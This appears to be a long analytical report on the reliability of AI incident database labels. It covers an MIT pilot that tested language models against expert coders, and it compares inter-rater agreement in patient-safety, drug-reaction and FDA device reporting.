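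The team developed the revised instructions for the EU risk level from errors on the same 10 incidents that it then used to score them. It also picked the best of several versions, and the winning score tends to be too high because it partly reflects luck. If six equally good versions each had a 60% chance of getting any one incident right, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would get eight or more of the ten right would be 67%. Versions tested on the same incidents are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. The model that proposed the clarifications also did best with them, and they may suit other models less well.

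Ten incidents are too few to settle any of this. If a model matches the consensus on eight of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Weighted kappa can be even more sensitive to a single rating. In one possible set of ten EU ratings, two experts agree on six incidents, differ by one tier on three, and choose "unacceptable" and "limited" for the last. Their kappa is 0.44. If the second expert had chosen "high" for the last incident, kappa would be 0.69, with the same six exact matches. The experts' actual kappa, 0.56, is between these values. The 100 severity ratings are more informative, but they also come from only ten incidents, and an article that is vague about one harm is often vague about others.

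The pilot's sample also has a different mix of domains from the database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes a copy of the tracker's data from 10 June 2026 with 1,498 incidents. Malicious actors account for 567 of these (38%), but two of the ten in the pilot (20%). Socioeconomic and environmental harms account for 24 (under 2%), but at least one of the ten in the pilot (10% or more). Including every domain was sensible for a first test, but the average agreement could be higher or lower on a typical batch of incidents.

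The results on cause are good partly because a third of the ratings are for an easy question, whether the incident came before or after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline* reports that no more than a few percent of incidents in any year came before deployment, so a coder who always answered "after deployment" would get almost all of those ratings right. Exact match doesn't correct for this. The team could report the three parts of cause separately, with a kappa for each.

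The MIT team acknowledges most of these limits. It treats differences of one or two incidents as noise, calls the study a pilot and plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents because it developed the new instructions on this sample. It doesn't discuss the unequal comparison between people and models. Its conclusion that the models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" is too strong for the evidence. The pilot better supports the narrower claim that several models are good enough on most fields to justify a proper test.

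### Models that repeat themselves

The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see how often it gave the same rating, which the report calls self-consistency. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the five taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, averaging 69%. The report doesn't specify whether the team required all three ratings to match or compared them in pairs.

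Haiku 4.5 was also one of the three models that most clearly beat the experts' agreement on severity. Its average consistency covers all five taxonomies, so it may have been more consistent on severity than on the others. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a coder by consistency alone. Answers that change between runs are a problem for anyone who looks up a single incident, because its label may depend on which run the tracker stored. They matter less for a total, where random errors in both directions can partly cancel out.

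A common remedy is to run the model several times and take a vote. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) classified each AIID incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. Under this rule, a category that the model chooses in 80% of runs wins the vote about 90% of the time. This improves accuracy when the category is right, but it makes errors more frequent when the model has misread the article and usually chooses the wrong category.

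Using models from different companies is a better check. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which tests a list of security risks from the software security group OWASP, used three models from three companies to classify 6,639 incidents independently. It treats agreement among all three as a sign of confidence and disagreement as a sign that the case is ambiguous. Most of the incidents came from technical security advisories, and only 342 were AIAAIC records based on news. The study describes its counts for the news-based categories as less reliable. This method can help find doubtful labels, but it can't replace human labeling because all three models can agree on a wrong answer.

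### The larger study

The MIT team plans to have experts review more incidents, and suggests using more than two reviewers for each. It is also considering having models score how relevant each category is instead of choosing one. This would help with incidents that fit several categories, such as a deepfake scam that could reasonably count as fraud, misinformation or a privacy violation.

The larger study does not seem to have been published by early December 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page repeats that agreement with expert consensus is comparable to agreement between two experts, and cites a "forthcoming" article. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, but its front page, *How is AI harming us?*, still says that a systematic validation study has not been completed. The only published benchmark for the comparison on severity is the kappa of 0.31, which neither page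 mentions.

The current tracker also differs from the version tested in the pilot. A company called Arcola AI runs the pipeline, and the severity scale has 13 types of harm instead of ten. The new ones are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. CSET's annotators disagreed more often on intangible harms like the first two. The data that Giudici and colleagues used also had separate severity ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm of each type, which made 30 ratings per incident. The pilot had ten, with no separate agreement figures for the three kinds.

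A convincing study would need perhaps 200 incidents chosen at random, plus extra cases from the rare categories. With 200 incidents, an exact-match rate of 80% would have a confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. At least three people should label every incident without seeing the model's answers, and the team should finalize the model and instructions before scoring begins. The study should report how many severe incidents the model missed and how many minor ones it overrated.

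### Relabelling the whole database

When the MIT team changed the tracker's severity scale in June 2025, it reclassified every incident up to number 1116. It planned to do so again after the pilot, with a new model and new instructions. Reclassifying every incident is better than using the new model only for new ones, because a change of model could otherwise look like a change in AI harm.

But figures from before and after relabelling are not directly comparable. A difference between the number of severe incidents in a 2025 chart and the number in a 2027 chart may come from a change of model or scale. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, used the tracker's labels to report an eightfold rise in malicious use since 2022, noting that the method had yet to be fully validated. Repeating that count today may give a different answer for the same years.

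Adding types of harm can also change the totals, because the tracker lets users filter incidents by their highest severity rating in any category. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of wrongly rating each type of harm "severe", and these errors are independent. About 18% of incidents that were not severe would pass a filter for severe incidents with ten types of harm, and about 23% would with 13. The number of severe incidents would rise even if no more harm had occurred. The new types would also add some incidents that are correctly rated severe.

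Comparisons between years can still be unfair when a single model rates every incident. Lawsuits and investigations reveal losses that the first stories missed, and older incidents have had more time for these to happen. Recent incidents may therefore look milder now than they will in a few years. Ratings of famous old cases may also reflect what the model learned about them in training. The human reviewers had instructions to ignore what they already knew, but it is hard to check whether prior knowledge has affected a model's ratings.

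Some trends depend on how the scale treats incidents without harm. An earlier page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, reported that toxic and malicious content had become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. On the current scale, and apparently on the earlier one, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Image, voice and video generators now account for about half of reported incidents, so a larger share of incidents probably involves such content. The number of negligible ratings would fall for that reason even if the typical deepfake were no worse. A fairer test would compare ratings from year to year only among incidents with toxic content.

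Counts of rare harms are especially sensitive to changes in individual ratings. According to the same page, only one incident had a direct environmental damage rating above negligible, so changing one incident's rating could double the count or reduce it to zero. Giudici and colleagues found that environmental harm was among the most concentrated types in their analysis, and they suggest that such patterns may help decide which harms need closer examination. The concentration is probably high because so few incidents have any rating above the lowest.

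Dated copies of the labels would let researchers compare the old and new labels for the same 1,498 incidents, calculate a kappa for each field, and see whether the changes were spread evenly across the years. If the new model raised ratings mostly for recent deepfakes, for example, part of any upward trend in severity would come from the relabelling.

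## How consistently patient safety and drug reports are classified

Hospitals have classified reports of harm for decades, and medical researchers have tested how consistently coders classify them much more often than AI researchers have tested their own coders. By medical standards, the agreement of 0.73 on harm type in the study of incidents involving children is ordinary, while the MIT experts' agreement of 0.31 on severity is low. Medical researchers have also found that letting coders discuss their disagreements, a popular remedy, can make labels look more reliable than they are.

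### How hospitals classify an incident

The World Health Organization developed the International Classification for Patient Safety (ICPS) so that hospitals could compare incidents from different sources. It includes a list of incident types, which describe what went wrong. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals Using Incident-Reporting Systems* (De Feijter, de Grave and colleagues, 2012) used a version with 13 types, including medication, documentation, medical devices, patient accidents, behaviour and clinical process, which covers missed diagnoses and delayed treatment. Each type has subtypes, and a report can have more than one type.

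Severity has its own scales. The NCC MERP index, named after a US council on medication errors, runs from A to I. Category A is for circumstances that could cause an error, and B to D are for errors that did no harm. The rest are for temporary harm (E), temporary harm that led to hospital care or a longer stay (F), permanent harm (G), harm that required life-saving treatment (H) and death (I). *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026) also describes a scale from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which grades temporary harm by how long the patient takes to recover. Harm that adds one night to a hospital stay and harm that adds three weeks could both be category F on the NCC MERP index but have different grades on the Harvard scale.

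Causes take more work to classify. *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments* (Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues, 2009) used a method called PRISMA. The analyst writes the event at the top of a tree, adds its causes below it, then adds the causes of those causes, and stops when there is no more objective information. The analyst then sorts the causes at the bottom, called root causes, using the Eindhoven Classification Model, which has five main categories (technical, organisational, human, patient-related and other) and 20 subcategories.

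A report from an English prison, quoted as an example of a medication incident in *Patient safety in prisons* (McFadzean, Davies and colleagues, 2023), shows how the three tasks differ. A patient ran out of epilepsy drugs and had no prescription to renew. Staff obtained one, but the pharmacy had no stock that day. The drugs arrived two days later, after the patient had had three seizures. Most coders would choose "medication" as the type. On the NCC MERP index, the severity would be E or F, depending on whether the seizures led to hospital care. For the cause, one analyst might stop at the lapsed prescription and the pharmacy's lack of stock. Another might also ask why nobody noticed that the prescription was running out, and add a third root cause.

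### Agreement on the type of incident

De Feijter and her co-author Richard Koopmans first classified 300 reports from a Dutch hospital and discussed them until they agreed. De Feijter then classified about 700 more, and Koopmans independently classified a random 10% sample. Their kappa was 0.73, but this covers only the main type of each report. About a fifth of the labels in the study were second or third types, and nobody tested agreement on those.

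The highest agreement was on formal investigations. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) analysed 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three Australian states. Two researchers classified 20 together and another 40 independently, and on those 40 their kappa was 0.95 for type and 0.82 for subtype. If the 40 had the same mix as the full set, the researchers disagreed on the type of one or two investigations and the subtype of six or seven. Their task was unusually easy because the investigators had already worked out what happened and written reports averaging 21.5 pages.

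But Bowditch and colleagues base their main finding on a different data field, contributing factors. They conclude that investigators focus too much on individuals, because 47% of the factors they classified concerned the people involved and the rest concerned tasks, equipment, the organisation and so on. The team met weekly to discuss unclear cases and kept its codebook up to date, but only one researcher coded these factors for each investigation, so there was no second set of labels from which to calculate a kappa. The 0.95 agreement figure therefore does not show that the labels behind the finding are reliable. The same problem arises whenever someone quotes one agreement figure for a whole AI incident dataset.

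Shorter reports can also be coded fairly consistently if coders may leave some out. McFadzean and colleagues had two coders classify incidents reported by prisons, without inferring anything the reports did not state. On the 20% of reports that both coded, kappa was 0.82 for the main type. *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks* (McMullan, Churruca and colleagues, 2024) used a harder source, hospital staff's brief descriptions of how a colleague's behaviour had endangered patients. The coders reached a kappa of 0.73, but they excluded 160 of the 395 reports (41%) because the descriptions lacked the detail needed to classify them. If they had been required to choose a type for every report, as in many AI datasets, they would have had to guess at those 160.

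Even two ICPS datasets may not be comparable. De Feijter and colleagues count a fall from a hospital bed as a patient accident, whereas Bowditch and colleagues have a separate type for falls, so their Australian data have 45 falls and only two patient accidents. Someone who merged the datasets by label would undercount accidents among the Australian patients because the falls would be left out.

### Severity, causes and the overall pattern

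Gaal, Verstappen and colleagues searched the records of 1,000 patients of Dutch family doctors and found 211 preventable incidents (*Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, 2011). Three reviewers independently checked a random sample of 50 of the records. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.58 on whether a preventable incident had occurred, 0.64 on its type and 0.63 on its severity.

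A study at a London hospital found the same figure for severity using a very different source. *Getting the whole story* (Van Dael, Gillespie et al., 2021) compared patients' complaints with staff reports of the same events. Two researchers coded a sample without seeing each other's labels, and their weighted kappa for the level of harm in 101 events that patients had described was 0.63. They left out events with too little information about harm.

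| What the coders decided | Study and material | Design of the check | Agreement (kappa unless noted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident type | Bowditch and colleagues, formal investigations | Two researchers, 40 investigations | 0.95; 0.82 one level down |
| Incident type | McFadzean and colleagues, prison reports | Two trained coders, 20% sample | 0.82 |
| Incident type | de Feijter and colleagues, staff reports, complaints and reviews of deaths | Two researchers, 10% sample after 300 joint cases | 0.73 |
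| Incident type | McMullan and colleagues, staff reports about colleagues | Two researchers, 20% sample | 0.73 |
| Incident type | Gaal and colleagues, family doctors' records | Three reviewers, 50 records | 0.64 |
| Problem described by the patient | Van Dael and colleagues, complaints | Two researchers, 108 events | 0.69 for three broad domains, 0.55 for seven categories (Gwet's AC1) |
| Severity | Gaal and colleagues | As above | 0.63 |
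| Severity | Van Dael and colleagues | Two researchers, 101 events | 0.63 (weighted) |
| Whether a preventable incident occurred | Gaal and colleagues | As above | 0.58 |
| Number of root causes | Smits and colleagues, staff reports and interviews | Sample from a larger set that included other departments | 0.45 |
| Category of root cause | Smits and colleagues | Same sample | 0.70; 0.63 for subcategories |
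| Category of root cause | Gaal and colleagues | As above, first cause only | 0.74 |

Comparisons between rows from different studies are less reliable than comparisons within a study, because the coders, the material and the rarity of the categories all vary between studies. Three of the studies tested broad and fine categories on the same material, and agreement was lower for the fine categories in all three. This is partly because coders who choose the same subtype have also chosen the same type, so percent agreement can't be higher for subtypes. Kappa could still have been higher, because chance agreement usually falls as the number of categories grows, but it was also lower in all three studies.

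Agreement also tends to fall when coders have to judge an event rather than describe it. In the emergency departments, analysts agreed less on how many root causes an event had (kappa 0.45) than on which category a cause belonged to (0.70). To count the causes, they have to decide when to stop asking why. Half of the events in the study had one root cause and 39% had two. If the test sample was similar, a kappa of 0.45 means two analysts found different numbers of causes in about a third of events.

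The general practice study doesn't fit this pattern, because the reviewers agreed better on cause (0.74) than on type (0.64). Gaal and colleagues compared only the first cause that each reviewer gave, which hides any disagreement over further causes. A random 50 of their records would also contain only about ten incidents on average, so changing one label could change these kappas considerably. The pattern is a tendency, and a well-defined question about cause may be easier to answer than a vague one about type.

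### Whether an event occurred and could have been prevented

The most basic judgment in a record review is whether care harmed the patient, which is called an adverse event. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) had a Dutch hospital committee review 50 records of deceased patients that it had already reviewed between 2013 and 2015, without seeing its earlier conclusions. The committee agreed with itself fairly well on whether an adverse event had occurred (0.64), but poorly on whether the event was potentially preventable (0.32). Of the 23 events compared, it considered 17 preventable in the first round and only 11 in the second. Klein and colleagues suspect this was because "preventable" was not clearly defined.

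The result also depended on whether the same specialist presented the record to the committee both times. Kappa for preventability was 0.64 when the same specialist did and 0.03 when a different one did. Each figure rests on only about a dozen events, but *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* reported a similar gap. One team of experts reviewed 25 patients' records twice, a year apart, and reached a kappa of 0.74 for whether a drug had harmed the patient. Kappa between different reviewers was only 0.24. Getting the same label from a language model on three runs shows only that the model is consistent with itself, which is easier to achieve than agreement between reviewers.

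When reviewers disagree, the number of events counted depends on the rule for combining their answers. In Klein and colleagues' study, 22 of the 50 records (44%) count as having an adverse event if the committee had to find one in both rounds, and 31 (62%) do if one round is enough. Eric Thomas and colleagues found in 2002 that estimated event rates in hospital records from Utah and Colorado also changed with the number of reviewers who had to agree.

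In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) had 30 physicians rate 319 cases to calculate how many physicians must call a case an adverse event before it probably is one. An example shows why one is often too few. Suppose 10% of cases are true adverse events, and each physician recognises 80% of these but also wrongly accepts 15% of the other cases, with each physician's mistakes independent of the others'. A case that one physician calls an adverse event then has about a 37% chance of being one. If a second physician agrees, the chance rises to about 76%.

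| Rule | Chance that an accepted case is a true event | Share of true events accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One physician says yes | 37% | 80% |
| Two out of two say yes | 76% | 64% |
| Three out of three say yes | 94% | 51% |

Most of the cases accepted with one physician are false alarms, while using three makes nearly all accepted cases true but misses about half of the true events. AI incident databases face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed events when editors or software decide whether an AI system was involved, and most leave that decision to one editor or one pipeline.

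### Discussion improves agreement only within the group

Many teams discuss their disagreements, and agreement measured afterwards can make a question look easier than reviewers first found it. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, a nurse independently reviewed 35 records as a check on the original review. The two reviews agreed on 30 records, for a kappa of 0.59, and on all 35 after further review and discussion. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three reviewers worked in pairs on a yes/no question about the cause of problems that patients had reported after leaving a Canadian hospital. The pairs' kappas rose from 0.14, 0.30 and 0.33 to between 0.62 and 0.76 after they re-rated the cases.

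Higher agreement after discussion could mean that the reviewers corrected each other's mistakes or that one persuaded the other. To tell these apart, researchers have to compare reviewers who took part in different discussions, as Timothy Hofer and colleagues did in a 2000 study that Klein and colleagues cite. Thirteen physicians carried out 741 reviews of 95 hospital records, judging how far medical care was responsible for patients' abnormal laboratory results, such as dangerously low potassium. They rated each record alone, discussed it with a partner and then rated it again.

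| Reliability of the ratings (1 is perfect) | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the problem, within a pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the problem, between pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality of care, within a pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality of care, between pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

After discussing a record, partners agreed much more with each other but hardly more with physicians from other pairs. If discussion had mainly uncovered facts that one partner had overlooked, all the pairs should have moved towards the same answer. Even before discussion, partners agreed more than physicians from different pairs did, which suggests that people who work together pick up each other's habits.

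Averaging independent ratings should improve reliability more than discussion, which raised it only from 0.36 to 0.40. By a standard formula, if one physician's rating has a reliability of r, the average of k independent ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.36, averaging two ratings gives 0.53, and averaging three gives 0.63. Averaging suits scores such as severity, while for categories such as failure mode the nearest equivalent is a majority vote.

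Klein and colleagues had hoped that a committee would be more reliable than a pair, and they point out that their 0.64 is well above Hofer's 0.40. But they acknowledge that the same committee held both discussions. Another hospital's committee might have reached different conclusions.

For AI incidents, this matters most where researchers treat a consensus as the right answer. The MIT team scored its eight models against such a consensus. Two other experts could have agreed on different severity ratings for the same ten incidents, and a different model might then have scored highest. The published labels in the study of children also come from one pair's discussions, so their reliability is probably closer to the pre-discussion figures than to perfect agreement.

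### Coding drug reactions with MedDRA

Patients and doctors describe the same side effect in many different words, a problem that AI incident researchers will recognise. The Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) gives coders at drug companies and regulators a standard term for each side effect. It has five levels, from very specific terms up to broad classes based mostly on parts of the body. Each lowest-level term is close to what a doctor or patient might write and belongs to a single "preferred term" on the next level up.

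A common dictionary makes it possible to pool data, but AI incident databases don't have one. *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* describes a project to combine side effect data from many statin trials that had used different coding formats. The project converted all the data to MedDRA, a dictionary that had 77,248 terms at its lowest level.

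There is little evidence on how consistently people use such dictionaries. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, screened 520 studies and found 12 relevant ones, only one of which had measured agreement between coders. In that study, two coders differed on 12% of the codes. Independent physicians found that 8% of codes deviated from the original description of the event, which is a check on validity as well as reliability. Other studies in the review found that the choice of dictionary could greatly change the summary of a drug's side effects.

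With so many terms, two coders would rarely agree by chance, so 12% disagreement would probably mean a kappa only slightly below 0.88. That is better than most of the figures for hospital incidents, which were sorted into about a dozen categories. The number of categories therefore matters less than the kind of decision. A MedDRA coder mostly matches a doctor's words to a term, which is close to pure description.

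*The Utility of Different Data Standards to Document Adverse Drug Event Symptoms* traces the cases that are still difficult to code to gaps in the dictionary, patient charts with too little detail, and differences in how coders interpret a case. In one example of a dictionary gap, two research assistants agreed that the symptom was weakness on one side of the body and the diagnosis was a stroke, but one of the dictionaries tested (not MedDRA) had no suitable term. A large dictionary can instead split reports of the same reaction between two terms. If some coders record the weakness and others record the stroke, neither count may be high enough for anyone to notice the reaction.

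### Judging whether the drug was the cause

A MedDRA term records what happened to the patient, but someone still has to judge whether the drug caused it. The Naranjo scale, a widely used aid, is a list of ten questions with points for each answer. Two of the questions are whether the patient improved after stopping the drug and whether the reaction came back when they took it again. Assessors use the total score to class the drug's role as definite, probable, possible or doubtful.

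Reviewers of hospital records often use a six-point scale from the Harvard study instead. A score of 3 means that medical care was probably not the cause ("less than 50–50 but close call", as quoted by Griffey and colleagues), and 4 means that it probably was, but again only just. Studies commonly count scores of 4 or more as adverse events. If one physician chooses 3 and another chooses 4, they hold almost the same opinion, but only the second has recorded an adverse event, and kappa calculated on the yes/no result treats this as a complete disagreement. Griffey and colleagues therefore advise researchers not to collapse such scales without a clear justification.

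Some studies count only harm "caused by" care, while others count harm that care contributed to. Griffey and colleagues warn that this difference can change estimates of harm significantly. CSET's stricter and looser tests for linking an AI system to a harm could have a similar effect.

People who classify AI incidents lack some of the evidence that makes drug reactions easier to judge. A doctor can sometimes stop a drug and see whether a patient's rash fades. Someone working from a news story about a crash can't test whether a different version of the driving software would have prevented it, though the manufacturer might be able to do so in a simulator.

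### Methods that AI incident studies could borrow

Griffey and colleagues' checklist has 44 items for reporting studies of medical harm. Its examples show what careful teams do, although the checklist doesn't prescribe one method or provide evidence that any method works. Five of the practices in these examples apply directly to AI incidents.

The first check happens before any real coding. In one Australian project, each data collector had to reach a kappa of 0.8 with a researcher before starting and again after two weeks. In a study of emergency departments, reviewers had to detect 80% of the adverse events in a set of test cases. These tests show whether people can apply the codebook, but errors in the answer key make the results less reliable.

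A second coder who can't see the first coder's labels should code at least a sample of the records. The sample should be large enough to estimate agreement precisely. With only 35 records, the Mexican study's kappa of 0.59 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.92. Researchers should calculate agreement separately for each field, before the coders discuss their labels.

In a Swedish study quoted in the checklist, two physicians assessed each record independently and then discussed it, and they had to mark any change to their original judgment. If they still disagreed, a member of a national health board's scientific council acted as adjudicator and made an independent assessment. Because the physicians marked their changes, other researchers could calculate how often they had agreed at first.

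| Practice | Use in AI incident studies |
|---|---|
| Test cases with a pass mark | No published pass mark. AIAAIC's volunteers had nine practice rounds, but they were rewriting the definitions at the same time |
| Independent double-coding | CSET, Jiao and colleagues, and the MIT pilot used two people. Allmendinger and colleagues used a second language model on a sample. Kumar and colleagues' second reviewer saw the original labels |
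| Agreement before discussion | Published by Jiao and colleagues and by the MIT team, but not by CSET |
| Separate figures for each field | Published by Jiao and colleagues, and by Allmendinger and colleagues for their two models but not for their human check. The MIT team pooled ten types of harm |
| Adjudication | CSET had colleagues review the labels, and Allmendinger and colleagues settled their models' differences by hand. In the other two studies, the original coders settled their own disagreements |

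Medical researchers often do not meet these standards themselves. Griffey and colleagues cite a review of studies that used the Global Trigger Tool, a common method for finding harm in patient records. Only 27% of the studies followed the tool's recommended procedure of two independent reviewers and a second stage of confirmation, while 17% used only one first-stage reviewer and 23% did not specify.

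For automated coding, the checklist also recommends that researchers describe any comparison with manual review. This is the item most relevant to the OECD's monitor, AIM. In a medical example, a reviewer checks a patient's record without seeing the software's results, then sees both sets of results side by side and can recheck the record. A second reviewer settles the remaining disagreements. For AIM, the equivalent would be a person coding the original articles before seeing the software's labels.

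### Limits of the comparison with hospitals

Hospital coders usually have better evidence than AI incident coders, who work mostly from news articles. A patient's chart contains test results, drug doses and notes made at the time, and PRISMA analysts could interview the person who reported the event. The closest medical parallels are therefore the short staff reports and the patients' complaints, where agreement on the type of problem ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. The 0.73 for harm type in the study of children falls within that range.

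For severity, however, the MIT experts' 0.31 is about half the figure in either medical study, and the poorer evidence is probably only part of the reason. Hospital scales usually require one rating for one patient, and their levels refer to things a chart records, such as treatment, permanent injury or death. The MIT reviewers had to rate ten types of harm for each incident, including harm to groups and to democratic norms.

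Agreement between coders on severity also doesn't show whether the patient's or the staff's account is right. Van Dael and colleagues found 446 events that both a patient and a member of staff had reported. In 60% of them, the patient described more harm than the staff member did. Of the 78 events that patients said had led to major harm or death, staff had reported 69% as low harm, no harm or a near miss. Coders could label every account correctly and still get very different severity distributions from the patient and staff reports. The severity recorded for an AI incident may similarly depend on whether a reporter interviewed the victim or quoted the company.

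Patient safety studies can also compare the number of incidents with the amount of care given. Gaal and colleagues' 211 incidents came from 8,401 contacts between patients and their family doctors, or about 2.5 per 100. AI incident databases have no comparable count of how often AI systems are used. Even within one hospital, the mix of problems found depends on the source. At the hospital de Feijter studied, problems with diagnosis made up 0.8% of the labels on staff reports, 9.7% of those on complaints and 16% of those from reviews of deaths.

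Hospital researchers can also check a code against the patient's chart or a doctor's diagnosis, which is a stronger test than whether two coders agree. *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes* (Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 studies of the codes that hospitals use for injuries. Coders agreed reasonably well, with an average kappa of 0.67. But when researchers checked the codes against charts or diagnoses, they found that the codes had captured an average of only 62% of the true cases, though they correctly excluded 92% of the others. The codes captured 84% of poisonings but only 36% of self-harm cases, where the coder needs to know what the patient intended. Most records in the public AI databases have no comparable source to check the codes against.

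## Reports that manufacturers must file on medical devices and automated vehicles

Two US regulators already require companies to report harm involving their products, including some that use AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports on crashes involving automated driving. Companies often have evidence that journalists lack, and these requirements capture many events that no newspaper would cover. The requirements improve the quality of the labels less, because the company usually chooses them, often before anyone has investigated.

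### What a device report contains

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events to the FDA, and patients and doctors may also report them. The FDA publishes the reports in the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a new system, AEMS, would replace MAUDE by the end of May. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), warned companies that the move would end support for some of the codes used in device reports. A trend in one of those codes could therefore stop in 2026 only because the FDA changed systems.

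The sender of a report picks an event type, such as death, serious injury or malfunction. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Many malfunction reports therefore describe events that would count as near harm or an issue in the AIID, so counting all reports does not give the number of injuries. The sender also chooses codes for what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient, and describes the event in free text.

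The codes are often uninformative. In openFDA's count of device problems reported from June to October 2026, the third most common code, with 71,178 uses, was "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem". Senders chose "Insufficient Device Problem Information" another 17,327 times, and 13,293 times they reported that no suitable code existed. They used "Computer Software Problem" 10,231 times, which could cover a faulty AI model or an ordinary bug.

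Some reports also cover many events at once. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* of these summary reports. The FDA said it had ended its main programme for them in 2019, but it kept allowing them through undisclosed exemptions. In 57% of the summary reports, the company chose the code for no identified problem. In 11%, it wrongly stated that the report contained a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. The OECD monitor's composite records have the same problem, but here the form has a field for the number of events and companies filled it in incorrectly.

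### Deaths under other event types

Death should be the easiest outcome to code. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021) compared the event type with the free text in MAUDE reports from 1991 to April 2020. A software search for phrases such as "patient expired" found 290,141 reports. Senders had classified 52% of these as deaths. They had classified the other 139,000 or so as injury, malfunction or "other", or had given no event type.

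Many of the phrases did not refer to a death, so the researchers read a random sample of 1,000 reports from outside the death category, along with others selected by search term. They estimated that the patient had died in 23% of the reports outside the category, or about 31,552. When these are added to the reports that senders had classified as deaths, they make up 17% of the total, and a search for deaths by event type would miss them. The event type therefore has a sensitivity of about 83%, measured against the free text. The misclassification matters because the FDA routinely reviews every report classified as a death but not every report in the other categories.

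Not all of the 31,552 reports were miscoded. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that a report should count as a death only if the reporter believes the device was, or may have been, a factor. If an infusion pump's alarm fails and the patient dies of cancer a month later, "malfunction" may be the right code. But Lalani and colleagues note that senders must also choose "death" when the cause of death is unknown, and a company has an incentive to conclude that its device was not to blame. To find the true error rate, someone would have to judge the cause of each death from a short narrative, and physicians who made similar judgments from full hospital records often disagreed.

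The death category also includes reports with very weak evidence. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents*, a study of devices such as heating pads, found that its death reports included contacts from consumers and allegations about house fires. The study recommends different follow-up for each kind of report, such as establishing the cause of death or identifying the product. A single reviewer classified the devices and corrected some of the codes, so the study has no figure for agreement between reviewers.

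### Finding the reports that involve AI

None of MAUDE's fields records whether a device uses AI. Researchers have to start with a list of AI devices and search for reports about them, so their totals depend on the list. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* started with 691 devices and found 489 reports, all about 36 of the devices.

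The choice of which devices to include can change the results considerably. Some blood glucose meters contain no machine learning but send their readings to a separate program that does. DarioHealth's glucose monitoring system accounts for 275 of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues found, so a researcher with a stricter definition might remove up to 29% of the data. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes accounts for another 319. The reports are highly concentrated in a few products. The researchers say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product codes in their table account for only 82%.

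A report about an AI device may also have nothing to do with its AI. If the arm of a mammography machine moves without a command and hits a patient, the report will appear in a search for AI devices even if the image-reading software worked correctly. Many of the malfunction reports about the Dario system concern mistakes by users, one of whom had used an expired test strip.

Babic and colleagues read some of the narratives and found event types that did not seem to fit. Both deaths in their data were of Dario users whose families had called the company, and according to both reports, the death was unrelated to the device. In another case, a hospital patient developed serious chest pain after HeartFlow's heart analysis gave a false negative result, and the company traced the error to an analyst's mistake. HeartFlow reported an injury, which the researchers consider inaccurate because the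 software was not at fault.

That last criticism is debatable. As the researchers explain, FDA rules count user error among the factors that can make an event reportable, so "injury" may have been the correct choice. The label would mislead only someone who took it to mean that the AI had injured a patient. The coding of the Dario deaths is more clearly mistaken. The study gives examples of wrong event types but doesn't estimate how many of the 943 are wrong.

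It does measure missing information, and reports about AI devices had more of it.

| Field | Missing in reports on AI devices | Missing in device reports overall |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the study's counts come to 65%, but even 65% is well above 43%. It is less clear that AI is the reason. A company that sells an app to consumers will often hear from people who don't return its calls, as DarioHealth noted in some of its reports. More than a quarter of the data comes from that one product, so the gaps could reflect who uses it.

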